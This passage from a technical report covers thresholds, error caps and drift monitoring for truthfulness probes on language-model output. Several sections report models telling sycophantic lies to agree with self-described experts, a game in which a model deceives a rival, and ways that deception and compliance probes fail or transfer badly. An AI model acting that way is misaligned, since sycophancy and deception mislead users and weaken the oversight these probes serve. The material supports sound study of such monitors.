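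They also suggest two repairs, which *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares. The developer can assign each statement the highest loss it would cause at any stricter threshold, which preserves the guarantee but can be very cautious. The developer can instead apply the same correction to the average loss only, which is less cautious but has a guarantee only as the sample becomes very large. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee depends on how stable the chosen threshold is when the data change slightly, so other stable methods can have guarantees too.

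### What a 5% cap on accepted errors costs

*Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) tests how well a developer with few labels can cap the share of accepted items that are wrong. Seven open language models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters wrote solutions to school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Balaji scored the solutions with five types of classifier, including a linear probe on hidden activations, and set thresholds using 67 to 158 labelled problems per model. For six of the seven models, the labelled sets included only 6 to 24 wrong solutions on average.

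The standard method considers up to 20 possible sizes for the accepted set. For each, it counts the errors among the highest-scoring validation solutions and calculates the highest error rate that is still compatible with that count. It then accepts the largest set for which this upper limit is below the cap. Balaji allowed a 10% risk of failure overall, which leaves 0.5% for each of 20 sizes. Even a set without a single error must then satisfy

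$$0.95^a \le 0.005$$

where $a$ is the number of accepted validation solutions. The smallest possible $a$ is 104. That is more than all the labelled problems for four of the models, and two thirds of the largest set.

With a 5% cap, every classifier accepted less than 0.1% of new solutions on average. Balaji also tried looser caps, set at three quarters of each model's error rate. Averaged over the seven models and three main classifiers, the standard method still accepted just 5% of solutions and found no usable threshold in 90% of the random splits.

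Part of this loss comes from checking so many set sizes. Balaji's improved method uses the training data to fix the candidate thresholds in advance. It first tests a threshold strict enough to plausibly pass but loose enough to accept as many solutions as certification requires, then tests lower thresholds until one fails. Because it stops at the first failure, it can use the full 10% risk at every step. This raised the average share of solutions accepted from 5% to 16% and the share of splits with a usable threshold from 10% to 28%.

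Better ranking also increased the number of solutions accepted under a given cap. At a cap equal to the model's own error rate, the probe accepted 1.8 times as many solutions as a classifier based on the model's word probabilities. In a simulation with a 12% cap and 16% of solutions wrong, about 200 labelled problems were usually enough to find a threshold for a classifier with an AUC of 0.76, and about 500 were enough for it to accept half of the solutions. With an AUC of 0.66, even 3,000 problems weren't enough to accept half.

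SAPLMA's AUC on the generated sentences was also 0.76, but 51% of them were false, which makes any such cap much harder to meet. If its scores followed the two bell curves used earlier, a threshold that let through 5% of false sentences would accept about 26% of true ones, and 17% of the accepted sentences would be false. To reduce that 17% to 5%, the threshold could accept only about 1.4% of true sentences, or roughly two of the 119 in the test. This estimate is rough because it relies on the far tail of the curves, but a 5% cap on the share of accepted sentences that are false would clearly accept far fewer true sentences than a 5% cap on the share of false sentences that are accepted.

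Balaji's results cover maths solutions from small models, not individual factual statements, but the minimum of 104 follows from arithmetic alone, so it applies to statements too.

### When a guarantee is mostly silence

A method that usually flags everything can meet its overall guarantee even if the thresholds it does return are often wrong. If the overall risk of failure is at most $\delta$ and the method returns a threshold with probability $P$, the chance that a returned threshold lets the error rate exceed the cap can be as high as $\delta/P$. In one of Balaji's simulations, the standard method returned a threshold in only 0.4% of draws, and 69% of those thresholds failed, though the overall failure rate was under 0.3%. Most of these failures were mild, with a median error rate about 1.11 times the cap.

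Developers act only on the thresholds they receive, so they need to know how often the method returns one. Balaji's simulation can estimate this from the classifier's AUC and the error rate on the training data, before anyone labels the validation set.

The guarantee also fails if the system uses the classifier's score to choose what to show. Balaji let two models write up to 32 solutions to each problem and kept only the highest-scoring one, but set the thresholds on solutions that had not been selected this way. For one model, the error rate among accepted solutions chosen by the probe rose from 0.87 to 1.52 times the cap, while for the other it hardly changed. Azaria and Mitchell's proposal to delete a doubtful sentence and have the language model write another creates a similar selection effect, because the system keeps trying until a sentence passes. The validation set should therefore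 consist of sentences that went through the same selection process.

### Caps that need fewer labels

In *Pause and Reflect*, Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) cap the third quantity, the share of all questions that a system answers wrongly. A language model solves each question 16 times, and a weighted vote picks the answer, with better-looking solutions counting more. The winning answer's share of the vote is the score. Conformal risk control uses 200 labelled questions to set the threshold below which the system declines to answer. Here are two of their results, averaged over 20 splits.

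| | School maths, 1.5-billion-parameter model | Hard competition maths, 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong with no threshold | 13% | 47% |
| 10% cap: questions answered | 95% | 55% |
| 10% cap: answers that are wrong | 10% | 17% |
| 5% cap: questions answered | 80% | 45% |
| 5% cap: answers that are wrong | 5% | 10% |

These systems remain useful at a 5% cap, unlike Balaji's, largely because their guarantee is weaker. The cap limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including unanswered ones, so the share of answers that are wrong can be well above the cap, as it is for the hard problems. The guarantee also holds only on average over splits, so it needs a much smaller margin. With 200 validation questions and a 5% cap, the method allows nine wrong answers, one fewer than if the cap were applied directly to the observed error rate.

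Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, object to capping this quantity. They argue that anyone can see whether a system answered, so the chance that a given answer is correct is more useful. Their method fixes the share of questions to answer, which needs no labels, then calculates a lower limit for the share of those answers that are correct. Their best version averaged 75% correct answers over six datasets. The calculation treats the model's accuracy on the labelled sample as its exact accuracy, so with few labels the limit is less certain than it looks. The method also gives the limit only after the developer has chosen the share to answer, so a developer with a fixed error tolerance would have to try several shares.

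Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also used conformal prediction to give two-class probes a "neither" label. The method returns every label that the score doesn't rule out. For statements like those in the validation set, the returned labels include the right one with a chosen probability. This guarantee doesn't cover statements about invented places and medicines if the validation set contains none, which may help explain why the probes missed so many of them.

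### The cost ratio behind a cap

Choosing a cap doesn't avoid the question of costs, because every threshold implies a cost ratio. The Neyman–Pearson lemma states that the best rule under a cap on the share of false statements accepted is to accept a statement when its score is at least $L$ times as common among true statements as among false ones, with $L$ chosen to meet the cap. The cost rule has the same form, so the implied cost ratio is

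$$r = L \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

This is the odds that a statement exactly at the threshold is true. With SAPLMA's two bell curves, a 5% cap gives an $L$ of about 3.1. On the test sentences, of which 48.6% were true, the cap implies that a false acceptance is about three times as bad as a false flag. If 95% of sentences were true, the same cap would imply a ratio of about 60. If only 10% were true, the ratio would be about 0.35, which makes a false flag the worse error. Few developers change their view of how bad each error is by this much when the base rate changes.

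A 10% cap on the share of accepted statements that are false requires accepted statements to be at least 90% likely to be true on average. A cost ratio of 9 is stricter because it requires this of every accepted statement. If calibrated scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the statements above a threshold $t$ are true with an average probability of $(1+t)/2$. This average is 90% at a threshold of 0.8, which corresponds to a cost ratio of only 4. If 95% of all statements are true, accepting everything meets the 10% cap, so no filtering is needed.

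With a good classifier, using the full allowance of a cap can also let through false statements even when a stricter threshold would lower the average cost. Suppose half of all statements are true, the scores for true and false statements form two bell curves with an AUC of 0.99, and a false acceptance costs 9 while a false flag costs 1. Using all of a 5% cap means accepting 5% of false statements and flagging 5% of true ones, at an average cost of 0.25 per statement. The cost rule would accept only 1% of false statements and flag 16% of true ones, at an average cost of 0.13.

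A cap is therefore the better choice when the limit is a real requirement, such as a contractual maximum, and there are enough labelled falsehoods to enforce it. Otherwise, a developer can use the implied ratio to check a proposed cap. For example, setting a 5% cap for SAPLMA on text that is 95% true means accepting the loss of about 60 true statements to stop one more false one. If that seems far too many, the cap is too strict.

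## Whether a tuned threshold holds on new topics and new mixtures of statements

A tuned threshold holds well when the new statements come from the same source as the validation split. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained probes that score a language model's solution to a maths problem after every token and stop the model once the score falls below a threshold. They chose each threshold to make the system give up on a target share of problems. They randomly split the test problems in half, set the threshold on one half and applied it to the other, repeating this 20 times for each trained probe. For both language models and both sets of problems, the share given up on differed from the target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average.

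A target for the share of solutions withheld is easier to hit than a limit on errors, because the threshold is a percentile of the scores and would hit the target even if the scores were meaningless. The error rate among the remaining answers can still vary widely. When the system withheld 90% of solutions, 99% of the remaining answers to school maths problems were correct, but only 64% of the weaker model's remaining answers to competition problems were.

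Random halves of a dataset differ only by chance, but a new source can differ in the share of true statements, the scores its statements receive, or how well the classifier ranks true statements above false ones. These changes need different remedies.

### When only the base rate changes

Suppose a developer calibrates a classifier on text that is 50% true and uses it on text that is 90% true. By Bayes' rule, as before, the odds that a statement is true are the odds for the source as a whole times $L$, a factor that depends on the statement's score. If $L$ stays the same for every score, the change of source multiplies all the odds by

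$$k = \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate at calibration and $\pi'$ the base rate in use. Here $k$ is 9. The cost rule requires odds of at least $r$ on the new text, so the threshold on the old scale is the score at which

$$\frac{t_{\text{old}}}{1-t_{\text{old}}} = \frac{r}{k}$$

With a cost ratio of 4, the threshold was 0.8 on the original text. On the new text, the odds implied by the original score need to be only 4/9, which corresponds to a score of 4/13, or about 0.31. The threshold should be lower for a more truthful source because a statement with a doubtful score is less likely to be false when few statements are false.

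| Calibrated score on text that is 50% true | Chance of being true if 90% of the text is true | Chance of being true if 20% of the text is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 69% | 6% |
| 0.31 | 80% | 10% |
| 0.50 | 90% | 20% |
| 0.80 | 97% | 50% |
| 0.94 | 99% | 80% |

If the developer leaves the threshold at 0.8, the system will flag statements that have a 90% chance of being true. On text in which only 20% of statements are true, the same threshold would accept statements that are as likely to be false as true, so the developer should raise it to about 0.94.

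Someone who tunes by searching for the lowest cost can make the same correction without calibrated scores by dividing the cost ratio by $k$ and rerunning the search. In the twelve-statement split used earlier, a cost ratio of 4 gave a threshold of 0.94. For text that is 90% true, $k$ is 9, so the ratio becomes 4/9 and the threshold drops to 0.69.

A change in the base rate can therefore cancel out a change in costs. Azaria and Mitchell tuned SAPLMA's thresholds on sentences of which 48.6% were true, apparently with equal costs. On text that is 90% true, the same thresholds would suit someone who considers a false acceptance about 9.5 times as bad as a false flag. A threshold set to cap the share of false statements that are accepted needs no correction, because the base rate doesn't affect that share.

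The developer has to know the new base rate, and can estimate it without new labels from the share of statements that the system accepts. If the system accepts a share $a$ of true statements and $b$ of false ones, and a share $q$ of the new statements, then

$$\pi' = \frac{q-b}{a-b}$$

At a threshold of 0.5, SAPLMA accepted roughly 85% of the true sentences and 56% of the false ones. If it accepted 80% of the sentences from a new source, the estimated base rate of true sentences would be 0.24/0.29, or about 83%. Because the denominator is small, an error of one percentage point in the acceptance rate $q$ changes the estimate by about 3.4 points.

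All of this assumes that true and false statements each keep the same distribution of scores. That is plausible if the same language model answers the same kinds of question in different proportions, but less so if a better model replaces it. The better model may stop making crude errors before subtle ones, so its false statements would tend to score higher than the old model's did. The correction would then lower the threshold too far.

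Cherif tuned thresholds for F1 on one set of questions and applied them to another. Thresholds from the question sets where most answers were wrong gave an F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 on other sets of that kind, but only 0.06 on the commonsense questions, where 2.5% of the answers were wrong. He attributes these results mostly to differences in how often the answers were wrong. But F1 also depends on the base rate, so these figures are weak evidence about the thresholds themselves. Flagging every answer as wrong would give an F1 of about 0.05 on the commonsense questions, 0.85 on the open-domain ones and 0.96 on TruthfulQA. The question sets also differ in subject and difficulty, so the odds correction alone might not have fixed the thresholds.

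### When the scores shift but the ranking survives

A change of topic or style can move all the scores up or down while leaving their order nearly intact. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) measures this for probes that detect whether a language model is complying with a request. Their thresholds work in the same way as a truthfulness classifier's. The study tested the probe and threshold from each of 20 domains on the other 19, for a total of 380 pairs.

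| | Same domain | Different domain |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUC | 0.952 | 0.943 |
| False positives at a threshold set for 5% | 5% | median 7%, but 26% to 31% at the 95th percentile |
| Calibration error after Platt scaling | 0.023 | 0.156 |

The ranking got only slightly worse, and the AUC was at least 0.79 in every pair. The threshold also worked tolerably in a typical pair, but in the worst 5% of pairs it produced at least five times as many false positives as intended. A developer who tested the threshold on only one or two new domains could easily miss these failures.

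If the classifier still ranks statements well on new data, a few labels can improve the threshold a lot, because the developer has to estimate only one number. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) applied Jev, the decision model described earlier, to 31 benchmarks of alignment failures, meaning behaviour by AI systems that goes against what people intended. Choosing the threshold with ten labelled items from a benchmark closed most of the gap in F1 between the original threshold and the best possible one.

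Several findings weaken this result. Even thresholds fitted by cross-validation did worse than simpler choices on ten of the 31 benchmarks. On four of those ten, 70% to 94% of the items were failures, so flagging every item already gave an F1 between 0.82 and 0.97 and left little to gain. Fitted thresholds also brought no clear benefit on the benchmarks whose labels were validated rather than produced by a judge model. Ten labels are too few for a strict guarantee, because a 5% cap requires at least 59 false statements for each new topic.

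The scores can also shift because the developer changes the classifier. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that the developers of an earlier deception probe warned that small changes, such as reading a different layer, caused large swings in the share of deceptive responses caught. That probe's published performance could be reproduced only by copying an oddity in its code, which set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores for individual tokens, while the written method used the average score for each response. Scores for single tokens usually vary more than averages do, so the two procedures can give quite different thresholds.

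### When the ranking fails

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on tasks missing from their training data. The seven datasets covered general knowledge (Natural Questions and SimpleQA), questions with supporting text (TriviaQA and SQuAD), biology (BioASQ) and maths word problems (SVAMP and GSM8K). In the main experiments, the language model Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions, and a judge model labelled the answers by comparing them with reference answers. A linear probe learned to predict these labels from Qwen's activations at the end of each answer.

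The researchers held out each of the seven datasets in turn and trained a probe on the other six. They wanted the probe to accept at most 30% of the wrong answers in the held-out dataset. They compared the default threshold with one set by the split conformal method and one set by a more cautious conformal method designed for settings where the task itself can change.

| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Correct answers accepted, average |
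|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Split conformal | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Multi-task conformal | 9% | 23% | 24% |

The default threshold missed the target on average, and by a wide margin on some tasks. Split conformal met the target on average, but in at least a fifth of the tests it accepted 47% or more of the wrong answers. Its guarantee depends on exchangeability, which a new task can break. The multi-task method accepted less than 30% of the wrong answers in at least 80% of the tests, but it rejected about three quarters of the correct answers.

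Under the cost rule, this caution achieves little. The comparison here treats the averages as results for a single set of answers, half of them correct, with $r$ as the cost ratio. Per pair of one wrong and one correct answer, the expected cost is $0.25r + 0.44$ with split conformal, $0.09r + 0.76$ with the multi-task method and 1 if the system flags everything. The multi-task method has the lowest expected cost only when $r$ is between 2 and about 2.7. Above that, flagging every answer without the probe has a lower expected cost.

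Azizian and colleagues argue that a strict threshold removes clear answers as well as doubtful ones, because the probe measures the wrong direction in the activations. A linear probe scores an answer by how far its activations lie along one direction. If correct and wrong answers to a new task differ along another direction, the probe picks up only part of that difference.

Suppose that, along the best direction for the new task, the average correct answer lies three standard deviations above the average wrong one, and that both groups form bell curves of the same width in every direction. A probe that uses this direction has an AUC of 0.98. For a second probe, whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the best one, the gap is only 0.9 standard deviations and the AUC is 0.74. If both probes use a threshold that accepts 9% of wrong answers, the first accepts 95% of the correct answers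 and the second accepts 33%. Most of the correct answers that the second probe rejects are easy cases for the first. Neither a stricter threshold nor recalibration can recover them, because the second probe's scores no longer contain the information.

The probes in the study pointed in different directions, and most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes had a similarity above 0.7 and transferred well to each other's tasks. Azizian and colleagues also built a probe for the seventh task by combining the directions of the other six, but it did worse than a probe trained on the seventh task itself. A more complex classifier, which sent each answer to some of 16 small networks, did no better than the linear probe trained on the same six tasks.

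### How far probes carry over

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found much broader transfer in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind ranked statements of the other kinds well. But the probes were close to chance (AUC about 0.55) at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model gave up its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise.

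They also failed when the researchers began each prompt with an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, followed by one of Azaria and Mitchell's statements. In that test, however, a true statement counts as the lie because it goes against what the user expects. The failure is therefore better evidence about detecting dishonesty than about telling true statements from false ones.

A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists even where training on a single domain doesn't reveal it. They also object to comparing probes by ordinary cosine similarity, because it gives thousands of directions in which the activations barely vary as much weight as the rest. A version weighted by how much the activations vary in each direction was a much better predictor of how well probes transferred ($R^2$ = 0.98, against 0.56).

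This weakens the claim that language models have only separate, incompatible representations of truth for different tasks. It helps a developer less, because the joint probe was trained on examples from every domain it was tested on. When Azizian and colleagues included the target task in the training mixture, their probe also performed nearly as well as one trained on that task alone. The two studies disagree about what language models represent, but both suggest training on examples of the text that the classifier will judge. Ying and colleagues tested five kinds of truth with short statements written or selected for the purpose, while the probes in Azizian and colleagues' seven-task study judged a smaller model's own answers. Ying and colleagues also report AUCs, so even their successful transfers don't show that a threshold would have held.

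Difficulty can limit transfer even within one subject. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trained probes on four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using statements about which country a city is in. In Llama 3.1 8B, these probes also worked on statements that join two such facts, but much less well on statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the longer lists. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did worse on sums with two or three.

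Probe performance also depended on the layer and the prompt. In layers 4 to 10, probes ranked plain city statements almost perfectly but ranked their negated versions in almost exactly the wrong order. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. Asking the model "Is the following correct?" before each statement changed the direction that separates true from false, and the existing probes did much worse in some layers. A developer who rewrites the prompt should therefore retest the probe and its threshold, even if the statements stay the same.

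Transfer is most plausible between related tasks. Davidov and colleagues trained probes on school maths and used them on competition problems, and vice versa, and the probes ranked solutions nearly as well. This doesn't show that the threshold transfers too. Qwen solved 88% of the school problems and 43% of the competition problems, so a threshold that withholds a tenth of the school solutions would probably withhold far more of the competition solutions.

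### When validation can't reveal the problem

A probe can pass every test on familiar data and still measure something other than truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which the prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. The probe's task is to recover the true bit from the model's activations.

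With an ally, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same. A probe trained only on these cases can learn either one, and testing it on held-out ally cases can't show which it learned. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With Llama 3.1 8B, two probes trained under different system prompts both classified the held-out ally cases with 100% accuracy, so a threshold tuned on ally cases would have looked perfect for both. On the same set of rival cases, one probe had an AUC of 0.986 and the other 0.080, which means the second ranked the bits mostly in the wrong order.

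Training on ally and rival cases together gave an AUC of 1.000 in the main experiments. These probes had about twice as many training examples, so separating truth from the expected answer may not explain the whole gain. They also needed labelled cases of deception, which a developer may not have. The game is artificial, with one-character answers and a bit that the prompt states, so the probe may have read a retained copy of the prompt, but the point about validation doesn't depend on those details. SAPLMA's training data had a milder form of the same problem, because plausibility and truth mostly coincided in it.

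A larger validation split of the same kind doesn't help. The developer needs statements for which truth and the suspected substitute disagree, such as likely falsehoods and unlikely truths. *PARALLAX* (2026) suggests also comparing the probe with a classifier whose only input is an embedding of the text. If the two perform about equally well, the probe may be relying on wording instead of anything specific to the language model's internal state.

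### What to monitor in use

The share of statements accepted is the easiest thing to monitor, because it requires no labels. If the system normally accepts 70% of 1,000 statements a day, chance alone moves that share by about 1.4 percentage points, so a jump to 75% is unlikely to be noise. But the source may have become more truthful, which calls for a lower threshold, or all the scores may have drifted upward, which calls for a higher one, and the share alone can't distinguish the two. If the classifier gets worse at ranking true statements above false ones, the share might not change at all.

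Regularly labeling a small number of new statements can distinguish these cases. Suppose 2% of accepted statements are normally false, and someone checks 100 randomly chosen accepted statements each week. An alarm set to go off at six or more falsehoods would do so by chance about once in 65 weeks. If the share of false statements rose to 10%, the alarm would have a 94% chance of going off in the first week.

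The developer should label some flagged statements too, because the developer can't tell from accepted ones how many true statements the system is rejecting. If the system deletes flagged statements, it has to keep a record of them. The developer can sample the two groups at different rates as long as the calculation corrects for the difference. For example, if the developer checks one in 100 accepted statements and one in ten flagged ones, each checked accepted statement should count as 100 statements and each checked flagged one as ten when the developer estimates the base rate or searches for a new threshold.

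The developer should also count errors by topic. Suppose 90% of accepted statements are about a topic where 2% of them are false, and the other 10% are about a topic where 30% are false. The overall rate is 4.8%, which meets a 5% cap, but readers interested in the second topic would still see many false statements. A random sample of 100 accepted statements would include only about ten on that topic, so the developer should sample each important topic separately.

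Overall calibration can hide the same problem. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) examined answers with an initial confidence of 90% to 100% on exam questions from six topics. Cues in the model's written reasoning revealed errors that a single correction for all answers had missed. The paper recommends multicalibration, which adjusts the scores until they are calibrated within each relevant group as well as overall.

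Fresh labels from a topic also show whether a new threshold is enough. With 50 true and 50 false statements, an AUC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.05, which is precise enough to tell a useful ranking from chance. If the classifier still ranks statements well, the developer can reset the threshold for that topic; otherwise, the classifier needs new training data. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found that some detectors that rely on individual neurons ranked answers worse than chance in a new field. It recommends a separate detector for each field, or a system that sends each question to the right detector. Until the new detector is ready, the developer can flag every statement on the topic or have a person check them.
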